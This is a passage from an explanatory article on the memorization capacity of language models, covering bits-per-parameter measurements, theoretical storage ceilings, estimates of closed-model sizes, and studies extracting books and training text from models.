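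An adapter on the MLP layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while one on the attention layers stored 2.03, though both had about 37,000 parameters. The gap was much wider on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where they stored 2.27 and 0.53 bits. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because an MLP layer directly changes the result at a token's own position, whereas attention works through averages over earlier positions. Prompt tuning leaves the model unchanged and trains 190 lists of numbers that act like extra words at the start of the input. It used about as many parameters as the adapters and stored 0.19 bits in each.

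Their test with an untrained network shows how easily an experiment can underestimate capacity. They attached the rank-16 adapter to a frozen network with random parameters, and the adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 on a network trained on Wikipedia text. The random network gave the possible next tokens such small scores that no adapter could raise a token's probability above about 2%. Encoding a token at that probability still takes more than 5 bits, so the adapter could save at most about half of the 11 bits per token. The researchers then added one more trainable number, which multiplied all the scores. Storage rose to 3.23 bits per parameter, more than the 2.96 that the trained network reached with the same addition, so the adapter did not need a knowledgeable model beneath it.

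How much an adapter stores in normal use depends on the training method. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter to do three-digit addition in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model sees the correct answers. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts and receives a reward for the right ones. At the same accuracy, the supervised version held about three times as much information about its training examples, so we can't infer from accuracy alone how much of its capacity a model has used. The group also hid random numbers in some of the training answers. With supervised fine-tuning, the adapter stored 92% of the bits in two-digit numbers and 60% in eight-digit ones. With GRPO it stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a hidden number and so was not rewarded for it.

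### Why the figures range from under 1 to about 4

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) tests transformers on a lookup table that assigns a random number from 1 to 512 to each pair of numbers from the same range. The complete table has 262,144 entries of 9 bits each, or about 2.4 million bits, and a model cannot work out an entry from any rule. A fully trained transformer memorized 80% of the entries it was trained on, at 2.9 bits per parameter. When the researchers trained only the embeddings, the parameters that represent tokens as lists of numbers, and left the rest of the network random, the transformer memorized 5%, or 0.4 bits per trainable parameter. The lowest figure for a fully trained model comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026), whose small transformers stored 0.785 bits per parameter when they had to memorize random labels.

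| Study | What the model stores | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Song and Ye | random labels | 0.785 |
| *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* | a random table of numbers | 2.9, or 0.4 with only the embeddings trained |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | facts about invented people | 2, or 1 after 100 encounters per fact |
| Morris and colleagues | random strings | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA adapters | random strings | 2.0 to 3.4 |
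| Tan and colleagues, whole model | random strings | 3.95 |

Training time accounts for part of the spread. When Tan and colleagues trained their whole model for 16,000 steps, it stored 3.04 bits per parameter, against 3.95 after 256,000 steps. The figure was still rising at the end, by 2 to 4% for each doubling of training time. Their runs on larger pretrained models were much shorter, and three models from the Pythia family stored only 0.73 to 1.32 bits per parameter. These figures are low partly because pretraining on ordinary text makes random strings unlikely under the model. Their codelength therefore starts well above 704 bits (1,958 bits for the smallest Pythia model), and an adapter must remove this excess before any saving shows up.

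The two best-known figures, 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter, also come from experiments that repeated the training data very different numbers of times. Morris and colleagues trained their models for a million steps of 2,048 strings, or about two billion strings in total. A model with 20 million parameters reaches capacity at roughly 100,000 different strings, so it would train on each one about 20,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li's models trained on each fact 1,000 times. More repetition might raise Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2, although they doubt that longer training would add much.

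The two papers also define a stored bit differently. Morris and colleagues count any reduction in a string's codelength, and their model only has to continue that string. Allen-Zhu and Li count the names and attributes but not the wording, although their models must also learn to find a person's attribute whatever words surround it, which probably uses some of the parameters. Because the experiments differ in task, training time and architecture, these results don't show how much each difference contributes.

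The storage argument needs an upper limit on what a model holds, but each of these figures is only what a particular kind of training achieved. A cautious version should therefore use the highest figure, about 4 bits per parameter, and leave a margin above it.

### Estimating the size of closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the number of parameters in their leading models, so outsiders can't calculate the models' total capacity directly. Bojie Li, the chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, tried to estimate it from how many obscure facts each model knows. A fact such as the year a contest first took place cannot be derived from anything else, so a model that knows it must have stored it. If there are about 500 plausible years, storing the right one takes about 9 bits, or four to five parameters at 2 bits each.

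Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty, from the capital of Portugal to the research field of little-known computer scientists. He then tested models whose size is public. The current version of the study includes 93 of them, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rises by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size explains 91% of the variation in accuracy. Li uses this relationship to estimate the size of a closed model from its accuracy.

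The first version of Li's paper, in April 2026, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran Li's code and found two serious problems. The first was in the scoring, which subtracted a point for each wrong answer. Small models guess a lot, so their scores on hard questions should have been far below zero. The code replaced negative scores with zero, although Li had written that it did not. This raised the average for the smallest models from −0.39 to 0.05 but barely changed the score of the largest, which flattened the line relating accuracy to model size. With a flatter line, a small difference in accuracy implies a much larger difference in size.

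Their second finding was that 131 of the questions, over 9%, were ambiguous or had a wrong answer. Some were about a researcher who shares a name with others in the field. One was about which country Cape Simpson is in, with Greenland as the expected answer, but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. After Sturgeon and Chan fixed both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. They take the sixfold drop as a sign that the method is too sensitive to choices like these, and don't put forward 1.5 trillion as the true size. One reader correctly objected that removing the floor made the line fit the open models worse, with the share of variation explained dropping from 92% to about 82%.

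In his reply, Li agreed that the criticisms were fair and said that he and his AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days. His estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule and the set of calibration models. He concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version removes 89 questions and drops the penalty for wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant. It also gives ranges, putting GPT-5.5 between 1.5 and 15.1 trillion parameters, with a central estimate of 4.7 trillion.

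Even the wider range assumes that closed models learned obscure facts at about the same rate as open models of the same size, and the capacity experiments can't support that assumption. The 1,400 answers would fit into several thousand parameters, so answering the questions correctly is, by itself, almost no evidence of a model's size. A model trained on less obscure text, or taught to decline when unsure, would appear smaller than it is. Li's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus, for example, fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which he attributes to the later models refusing to answer more often.

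Other findings held up when Sturgeon and Chan tested them. Larger open models know more rare facts, and for mixtures of experts the total number of parameters predicts this better than the number in use at one time, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments would suggest. Models of a given size did not get better at the questions between 2023 and 2026, although they improved greatly on tests of skills such as coding. Li says this is because developers can find more compact ways to encode a skill but not a fact. That would fit the storage results, but the tests don't show how a model encodes either.

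Li's range of parameter counts for GPT-5.5 and a capacity of 2 to 4 bits per parameter give a total of 3 to 60 trillion bits, or roughly 0.4 to 7.5 terabytes. Most of this twentyfold uncertainty comes from the parameter count, because the estimates of bits per parameter differ by only a factor of two.

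## Could a parameter store far more than has been measured?

A parameter could store more than experiments have found, but no more bits than it contains. For a 16-bit parameter, that limit is four to five times the 3.5 to 4 bits that researchers have managed to store with random strings. Some proofs fit a thousand answers into each parameter, but those parameters must be at least a thousand bits long.

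The second premise of the storage argument is that the model can store *at most* C bits. This requires an upper bound that holds for every possible setting of the parameters, but a measured capacity is only a lower bound.

### Why the measurements are lower bounds

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues write in an earlier version of their random-string study, *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), that they are "only ever measuring a lower bound on model capacity". This is because gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting the parameters in small steps, can end at a setting that no small step improves, even though a much better one exists elsewhere.

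Their total can also miss some bits. They measure how much information a model stores about each string and add up the results, and they prove that this sum is never more than the information it stores about the whole set. Suppose a model is trained on two random lists of yes-or-no answers and stores only whether the lists agree at each position. It holds information about the pair, but none that helps to predict either list alone, so the sum is zero. This gap matters little to the storage argument, because a lookup table couldn't use such information to answer any question.

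The capacity measured in training may be lower than the most a parameter can store. The same paper claims elsewhere to be the first to measure "a clear upper-bound" on capacity, but this can only mean the level at which its own training runs stopped storing more. Li writes that a model with N parameters stores at most about 2N bits of facts, although Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter is what their training achieved. His estimates of model size need a true upper bound, because if a parameter can hold 4 bits, the same facts fit into a model half the size.

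### The ceiling from counting

Counting the possible models gives an upper bound on storage that holds for every training method. Each bit has two possible values, so a model with P parameters of b bits each has 2^(bP) possible settings. If the software always picks the most probable token, each setting produces exactly one list of answers to a given list of questions.

If N questions each get a random answer of h bits, there are 2^(hN) possible lists of answers. When hN is larger than bP, there are more lists than settings, so the model cannot produce some of the lists, however it is trained. For example, two 3-bit parameters have 2⁶ = 64 settings, while seven yes-or-no questions have 2⁷ = 128 possible lists of answers, so at least half of the lists are impossible for this model. Each further yes-or-no question halves the largest share of lists the model could produce. If a random list exceeds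 bP by 20 bits, the chance that the model can produce it is less than one in a million.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *MLPs are Hebbians* that if each parameter has a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters a network needs to store any possible set of facts must grow at least in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the number of possible answers. The proof makes no assumption about the network's design. Morris and colleagues prove a version of the same limit, showing that a model cannot memorize more bits than the trained model contains.

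The ceiling applies to arbitrary answers, which follow no rule. Levesque's Book B can give far more sums than it has bits because sums follow a rule. A lookup table can't use that rule, so the ceiling limits a table of sums as strictly as a table of random numbers. It doesn't limit how many sums a system can give if the system can add.

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a technique called chain of thought. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025) prove in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* that this extra text doesn't give models more room to memorize. With parameters of fixed precision, memorizing an arbitrary set of N questions and answers can take a number of parameters proportional to N, with or without chain of thought. The intermediate steps come from the same parameters as the answer, so they don't increase the number of possible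 parameter settings. The storage limit doesn't cover information from outside the parameters, such as documents in the prompt or web search results.

In practice, the ceiling is the size of the file that holds the parameters. At 16 bits each, the 65 billion parameters in the online commenter's example take up 130 gigabytes. Some of the 2^(bP) possible parameter settings are duplicates, because swapping two units within a layer, along with their parameters, leaves the output unchanged. Removing the duplicates lowers the ceiling only slightly, by about 43,000 bits out of 134 million for a layer with 4,096 units and 8.4 million parameters.

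Rounding can lower the limit much further. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their models' parameters to 8 bits and found that the models lost no facts. A rounded model with P parameters has only 2^(8P) possible settings, so the facts it recalls can take up at most 8 bits per parameter, whatever the precision of the original. The same argument applies to any model that still passes a test after rounding, and it needs no assumption about training.

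### Two random patterns per weight

The oldest results on neural network capacity concern the perceptron, a network with a single layer. It multiplies each of its n input numbers by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the products, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero and "no" otherwise. In 1965, Thomas Cover asked how many ways of labeling m points with "yes" or "no" a perceptron can produce. There are 2^m labelings in all, and he proved that the number a perceptron can produce is

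2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n−1)],

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of a. When m = 2n, the bracket contains exactly half of the terms for m−1, which add up to half of 2^(m−1). The perceptron can therefore produce exactly half of all labelings.

*Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) defines a perceptron's capacity as the number of points at which it can produce half of the possible labelings, because that share falls steeply around this number. With 100 weights, a perceptron can produce more than 99.99% of the labelings of 150 points, half of the labelings of 200, and fewer than one in a thousand of the labelings of 250. Each label is one bit, so the capacity is two bits per weight.

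Elizabeth Gardner, a British physicist, reached the same number in 1988 by a different method. *Storage properties of a quantum perceptron* (2021) explains that she wanted to know how many patterns a perceptron can handle, without specifying a learning rule. She considered every possible combination of weights and calculated the share that gives all the patterns their correct labels. This share shrinks with each added pattern and reaches zero at two patterns per weight. Her result is therefore an upper limit, unlike a figure from training.

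The limit of two depends on several assumptions:

- The patterns and labels are random, and there are many of them.
- The points are in general position, which means that no n or fewer of them are linearly dependent.
- The total only has to fall on the correct side of zero, by however small a margin.

If the total must exceed zero by at least one standard deviation, Gardner's formula gives a capacity of only about half a pattern per weight. Garcia and colleagues found that margins also matter inside a transformer. An MLP layer that stores the right answer to every question could still fail in use, because the attention layer before it passes on a slightly inexact version of the question.

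Capacity also depends on how similar the patterns are. *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* examines patterns that come in pairs. If the two patterns in each pair are identical and have the same label, the capacity rises to four patterns per weight. If no weights can classify both patterns in a pair correctly, it drops to zero. In the first case the perceptron gives twice as many correct answers but stores no more information, since the second pattern in each pair duplicates the first.

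Morris and colleagues cite Cover and Gardner for a capacity of up to 2 bits per parameter in single-layer networks. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure for facts is the same, apparently by coincidence. The single-layer limit can't serve as the upper bound in the storage argument, because language models have many layers and the random-string experiments exceeded 2 bits per parameter.

### A thousand answers per parameter

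Networks with many layers can read the individual digits of a parameter, which a perceptron can't do. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) use this in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* to prove that a transformer can memorize the labels of N input sequences with a number of parameters close to √N. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, that is roughly a thousand parameters for a million sequences, or a thousand labels per parameter. The vectors that represent the tokens must be some minimum distance apart, because otherwise the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to N.

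Their construction, which extends a 2022 method by Vardi and colleagues, works in three steps:

1. The transformer turns each input sequence into an ID number of its own. A single attention layer, which only has to take an average, is enough for this.
2. The million IDs form a thousand groups of a thousand. For each group, the parameters include one very long number that strings together the group's IDs and another that strings together its labels.
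3. The network picks out the two long numbers for the right group and goes through their digits. When it reaches the ID that matches the input, it returns the label in the same position.

This is literally a lookup table. However, the number that holds a thousand yes-or-no labels must be at least a thousand bits long, and the one that holds the IDs is longer still. A thousand parameters of about a thousand bits each total about a million bits, or one per label, so the construction uses fewer parameters only by making each one longer.

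Kajitsuka and Sato say this themselves. They multiply the number of parameters by the bits in each and get a total close to N. Since N yes-or-no labels have 2^N possible combinations, they conclude that no construction could use substantially fewer bits. An appendix covers shorter parameters and proves that the number of parameters rises as their length falls. For a million yes-or-no labels, again ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the trade-off looks like this:

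| Bits in each parameter | Parameters | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1 million |

A thousand 16-bit parameters can store at most 16,000 yes-or-no labels, not a million. Yu and colleagues make the same objection to the √N result, noting that it "inevitably leads to an unbounded parameter precision".

*Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026) describes networks of fixed size that can approximate any function in a broad class as closely as one likes. Almost all the information is in one enormous integer, which gets longer as the accuracy improves. The number of parameters alone therefore doesn't limit what a network can store. *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point about theoretical estimates of network size, which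 limit information only under further assumptions, such as finite precision. Real models have finite precision because they store each parameter in 16 or 32 bits.

### How close training comes to the ceiling

Nobody has proved where the true capacity of a 16-bit transformer lies between the 4 bits per parameter that experiments have reached and the 16 that counting allows. Ordinary training probably will not get much beyond 4. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision, gradient descent made little use of the extra bits. Even if the highest capacity that Tan and colleagues measured kept rising by 4% with each doubling of training time, reaching 16 bits would take about 36 doublings, or roughly 70 billion times as much training.

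Networks built by formula don't yet store more per parameter than trained ones. Garcia and colleagues calculated the parameters of an MLP layer directly from the facts it was to store. The number of parameters grew with the number of facts at the best possible rate, but their best version still needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as gradient descent did for the same facts. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre, 2025) proves that a small transformer without MLP layers can store at least a certain number of associations between a pair of tokens and the next token. For a model with 20 attention heads (units that work in parallel) of dimension 10, that minimum is 210 of the 2,500 possible pairs. Trained models stored more than the minimum, and the difference widened as the dimension of the heads increased.

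A better training method could still store more per parameter, so the measured figures show only that a model trained in the usual way probably doesn't hold a given table. Showing that it *cannot* hold the table requires a ceiling on storage, which can be either the number of parameters times the bits in each or the size of the smallest rounded copy that still passes the test. At the top of Li's range for GPT-5.5, the first ceiling would be about 30 terabytes with 16-bit parameters.

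In the bottle problem, a model with 278,000 parameters has room for just under 10% of the 729,000 answers at the measured 3.6 bits per parameter, 44% at 16 bits, and 87% at 32 bits. If the model answers 40% of a random sample correctly, we can rule out a lookup table at 3.6 bits per parameter but not at 16 or 32.

If the table is a billion times too large for the measured capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, it is still more than 200 million times too large at 16 bits per parameter and more than 100 million times too large at 32. Even at 32 bits, stored answers would cover less than one question in 100 million, so a model that got only 1% of a random sample right could not have done so by using a table.

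## Can a model hold the whole of its training data?

A model with 8 billion parameters can hold roughly a thousandth of its training text. The shortfall is far smaller for a model with a trillion parameters, and could nearly vanish under generous assumptions. Some models do store entire novels almost word for word.

The online commenter's conclusion, that training turns examples into general solutions, depends on this shortfall.

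### The size of the shortfall

Meta's Llama 3 family, released in 2024, includes a model with 8 billion parameters. Morris and colleagues say it was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, and *Hubble* (2025), a paper about models built for studying memorization, gives the same figure. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.

The amount of information in 15 trillion tokens is harder to estimate. A model that has learned English doesn't need to store what it can predict, so the relevant quantity is the codelength of the text under a good predictor. If this is 3 bits per token, the training text contains 45 trillion bits, about 1,600 times what the model can store.

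The figure of 3 bits per token is an assumption, but the true value is unlikely to be very different. Shannon's estimate of one bit per character gives about 4 bits for a four-character token, a typical length in English. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how well Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, predicts books that came out after its training. After quotations from older works were removed, the most probable 50-token passage in each book had a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. This corresponds to a codelength of 70 to 90 bits, or 1.4 to 1.8 bits per token. These figures are a lower limit for books, since average prose must take more bits than the most predictable passages. Even at 1.5 bits per token, the training text would be about 800 times too large for the 8-billion-parameter model. Repeated passages would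 reduce the total further, because a second copy adds almost no information.

Morris and colleagues describe the same text as "around 7TB", or 3.7 bits per token. An ordinary text file would be larger, since even storing each token as its number in a 32,000-token vocabulary takes 15 bits per token, or 28 terabytes in all. The 7 terabytes are therefore closer to a compressed size. Dividing them by the 32 gigabytes that the paper gives for the model's file yields a ratio of only about 220, because this counts all 32 bits of every parameter as used, which no training run has come close to achieving.

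The ratio of data to capacity depends on three numbers:

(tokens per parameter × bits per token) / bits per parameter.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio is 1,875 × 3 / 3.6, or about 1,600. A larger model trained on the same text has fewer tokens per parameter, so its ratio is lower. The largest open model in Li's study of obscure facts has 1.6 trillion parameters. The table assumes that models of different sizes train on the same 15 trillion tokens, at 3 bits per token. The last column uses the 16-bit ceiling.

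| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Data compared with capacity, at 3.6 bits per parameter | Data compared with capacity, at 16 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1,875 | 1,600 times | 350 times |
| 70 billion | 214 | 180 times | 40 times |
| 1 trillion | 15 | 12.5 times | 2.8 times |
| 1.6 trillion | 9 | 7.8 times | 1.8 times |

The Chinchilla rule of thumb, from 2022, estimates how much training text makes the best use of a given amount of computing. The *Hubble* paper's figures imply that the rule recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. That is 60 bits of data for each parameter, 17 times the measured capacity and about four times the 16-bit ceiling. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter model on nearly a hundred times as much text as the rule recommends, so the ratio of 1,600 reflects how developers train small models more than it reflects language models in general.

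The claim that the data cannot fit therefore weakens as models grow. For the 8-billion-parameter model, no plausible change to the assumptions would make room for the text. For a trillion-parameter model, the text exceeds the 16-bit ceiling by less than a factor of three, and the uncertainty about the bits per token is almost that large. At 1.5 bits per token, the factor drops to 1.4. Li's central estimate for GPT-5.5, 4.7 trillion parameters, would put the ceiling at 75 trillion bits, enough for all of Llama 3's training text. OpenAI has disclosed neither that model's size nor how much text it trained on, so outsiders can't calculate the real ratio. A trillion-parameter model still very likely doesn't contain all its training text, because ordinary training stores at most about 4 bits per parameter. However, this is a prediction about training, and the counting argument alone hardly supports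 it.

Even a model with 1,600 times too little capacity to hold its training data can store a lot of text. At 3 bits per token, 28.8 billion bits can hold 9.6 billion tokens, or about 96,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each. A retrieval account requires the model to keep only the training material it reuses.

### What happens as the text outgrows the model

Morris and colleagues tested this on ordinary text by training models of various sizes on samples from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. They cut the text into 64-token sequences and removed duplicates. FineWeb's makers had already removed duplicate documents, but cutting the text into short sequences created new duplicates, which made up between 1 and 2% of the sequences.

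To estimate how many bits each English sequence contained, the researchers needed a reference model. They used two kinds, a model of the same size trained on the entire dataset and a larger "oracle" model that predicted the text best. They counted a model as having memorized a sequence to the extent that it encoded the sequence in fewer bits than the reference did.

Measured against the oracle, memorization first rose with the size of the training set, as the smaller model captured more information about its few texts than the oracle did. It then fell as the set kept growing, because the smaller model began to use its parameters for patterns that many texts share. Its predictions on unseen text got worse as the training set approached the model's capacity and improved quickly once the set exceeded it. The improvement began at roughly 100,000 sequences, depending on the size of the model.

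In this pattern, called double descent, the error on new data usually falls, rises to a peak near the point where the model can only just fit its training set, and then falls again. Earlier work had linked the peak to the ratio between model size and dataset size. Morris and colleagues measured both in bits and found the peak where the two were about equal. One explanation they mention is that a model with no room left for individual texts has to share information between them, and this shared information helps it predict new text.

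If that explanation is right, it supports the commenter's reasoning, at least for these models. A model may still store particular texts after it runs out of room, because the measurements are averages. The models were also small and saw the same sequences many times. Developers of large models usually train on most of their text only about once, so those models never memorize their whole training set at any stage.

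The researchers also gave the models the beginning of a training sequence and checked whether they produced the rest exactly. With 32-token beginnings and a very small training set, the models completed every sequence. As the training set grew, the rate dropped but settled above zero, at almost exactly the rate for 10,000 sequences the models had never seen. Morris and colleagues conclude that in a large training set without duplicates, successful completions are due to generalization.

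A model can also keep a trace of a text that it cannot complete. Membership inference means guessing whether a text was in the training data, in this case from how well the model predicts it. It scored 0.97 on some models that could not complete a single training sequence, where 0.5 is chance. The trace weakens as the amount of training data grows relative to the model's capacity. For a version of GPT-2 with 1.56 billion parameters, the score was 0.96 with 19 million training sequences, 0.71 with 77 million and 0.55 with 171 million. If these sequences also had 64 tokens, at 3 bits each, the smallest set would have taken up about two thirds of the model's capacity, and the largest would have needed six times that capacity. A trillion-parameter model whose training data were twelve times its capacity would then keep too little about an average passage for this simple test to detect.

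Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object that Morris and colleagues go too far in treating extraction (getting a model to reproduce its training text) as poor evidence of memorization. They say that the supposedly unseen sequences may have had near-copies in the training data, and that researchers should account for lucky completions by measuring how often they happen. They tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, by giving it the first 50 tokens of each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, half from its training data and half from entries dated after its training.

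The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages, but the test's false-positive rate was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could have been ordinary prediction. It correctly produced the next 50 tokens for 0.74% of the training passages and for only one of the 5,000 later passages, and that passage turned out to contain text from the training data. Exact reproduction of 50 tokens is therefore rare, but it is good evidence that a model stored the passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, used a looser criterion on the same model. They found that for 1.42% of Wikipedia passages, the model had at least a one in 1,000 chance of reproducing the text exactly. Allowing a few different tokens raised the share to 2.57%.

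### Whole books

Texts vary very widely around these averages. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with public parameters on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated on file-sharing networks and that several developers used for training. The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of 10 characters. At each step, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, then calculated the share of the book that such passages covered.

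A probability of 0.1% is high for a sequence of 50 tokens, because the model must give each correct token an average probability of about 87%. In control tests on books that came out after the models' training, no passage came close to 0.1% except copyright notices and popular quotations.

By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had stored only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. The share was very small for almost every model on most of the 200 books. It stayed below 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta over its training data. But Llama 3.1 70B had stored about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. The chance of an exact reproduction was at least one half for 43% of *Harry Potter*.

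The researchers then tried to get the whole of *Harry Potter* out of the model. They gave it the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it write 50 tokens at a time, feeding back only what it had already written. When the model tried to stop at the end of a chapter, they inserted the heading of the next one. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capital letters and the marking of italics. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) similarly rebuilt *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* with Llama 3 models from the first 500 tokens.

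Commercial models also store books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering 95.8% of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of the experiments with other books yielded 10% or less.

At 3 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens contains 300,000 bits. Llama 3.1 70B can store 252 billion bits, so one novel takes up about a millionth of its capacity. The model is 180 times too small to hold all its training text, but it has room for hundreds of thousands of books. This ratio therefore doesn't show whether the model stored any particular book.

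A book's popularity is a better guide. Ma and colleagues could extract more of a book the more popular it was, which they think is because popular books appear many times in the training data. The 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues supports this. The seven largest models, from four developers, all stored the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain quotations repeated on many websites. Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all of them famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and lines from a speech by Barack Obama.

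Models of about the same size can store very different amounts of the same book, so popularity isn't the only factor. Llama 3.1 70B stored 49% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek V1 67B stored 3.9% and Qwen 2.5 72B stored 5.8%. Their developers have not disclosed whether they trained on Books3, so part of the gap may come from differences in training data. Training choices probably also matter, since newer Llama models usually store more of a given book than older ones of similar size.

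The 0.1% threshold also misses passages that are stored more weakly. In their 2026 paper on matched comparisons, Cooper and colleagues paired each book from the training data with a later book by the same author. They counted a passage as memorized if Llama 3.1 70B gave it a higher probability than any passage in the later book. By this standard, the model had memorized 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only one passage of *Killer Instinct*.

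Much of this stored text would almost never appear in an answer. With 100,000 attempts at each passage, a user could expect to get 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of seeing it once would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. The model holds information about such passages, but there is no practical way to look them up, much as with the small models that saved a little more than one bit per token on random strings. Only the smaller share of text that can practically be extracted could support the claim that models answer by quoting their training text.

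### Why a model might need to store rare examples

Models also store texts for reasons other than repetition. Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates from their data, and their models still stored far more bits about some sequences than others. They examined a model with 20 million parameters, trained on more English text than it could hold. Of the 20 sequences it had memorized most, 17 contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew that had slipped into the English collection. The model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from its first token alone. The way they measure memorization may explain part of this pattern, because a sequence that the reference model predicts badly has more bits to save.

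Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a theoretical reason why a good learner would store unusual examples. He considers classification, in which a program learns to attach labels to inputs, such as "bird" to photographs of birds. These programs often fit their training labels almost perfectly, including the wrong ones. In traditional theory this is a fault, since a program that memorizes noise should do worse on new data, but Feldman argues that memorizing can be necessary for the best possible accuracy.

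His argument starts from the fact that real data have a long tail. A collection of bird photographs contains many pictures of common species in common poses, and a very large number of rare combinations that appear only once. Suppose a program can't work out the label of a rare type from the other pictures. If it memorizes the single example, it will also label later pictures of that type correctly. This helps if the type turns up about once in every dataset of that size, but not if it is so rare that it never comes up again. The program can't tell from one example which kind it has seen, so it has to memorize them all to avoid missing the useful ones.

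Feldman proves that a program's expected error is at least

the best achievable error + τ × (the number of one-off examples that it gets wrong).

Here τ is the average frequency, in the whole population, of a type that appeared exactly once in the training data. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 types and 50,000 training examples, where the frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. τ is then about 0.47/50,000, which means that a type that appeared once would appear about 0.47 times, on average, in another dataset of the same size. About 17% of the training examples, or 8,500, belong to types that appear only once, and getting all of those types wrong would add 8 percentage points to the error. Guessing among ten equally common labels would get a tenth of them right, which reduces the added error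 to the roughly 7 points that Feldman gives. The best possible program has an error of about 15% on the same task.

As evidence, he points to training methods that protect privacy by preventing a program from depending on any single example. In reading handwritten digits, such a method reached 98% accuracy, compared with 99.2% for the same model without the protection. On photographs of house numbers, the figures were 82.7% and 92.8%. These methods also add random noise during training, which could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to memorization, so the gap is only an upper estimate of the accuracy lost by preventing memorization.

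Feldman's theorem depends on stored examples helping with similar cases. He notes that this is natural for programs that answer by finding the nearest stored example, and he expects neural networks to behave similarly. A nearest-example program does well on new inputs because it has memorized old ones, so good results on unseen inputs don't by themselves show that a system uses rules instead of stored examples.

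Feldman's argument needs some care when applied to language models, because his labels contain only a few bits each (3.3 for ten labels), whereas a 50-token passage contains about 150 at the assumed 3 bits per token. A language model can't store every unusual passage, and most of them wouldn't help it predict other text. The closest equivalent to his rare examples is an obscure fact that the model can't infer from the rest of its training data, such as the birth date of a little-known scientist. Feldman's reasoning suggests that, for the best accuracy, a model should store such facts even if they appear only once in training. But Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached their full capacity only when each fact came up about 1,000 times, so a large model trained on most of its text only once is likely to be missing many of these rare facts.

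## How does storage compare with the number of inputs a model answers correctly?

A complete table of answers for adding two ten-digit numbers would need about a billion times the storage of a model with a trillion parameters, yet transformers with about 60 parameters pass random tests of this addition. The comparison is less decisive for chess and writing tasks, where the evidence against a lookup table comes mostly from how rarely the test questions occur in the training data.

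Addition suits the storage argument well because anyone can count the possible inputs, pick some at random and check the answers.

### Ten-digit addition

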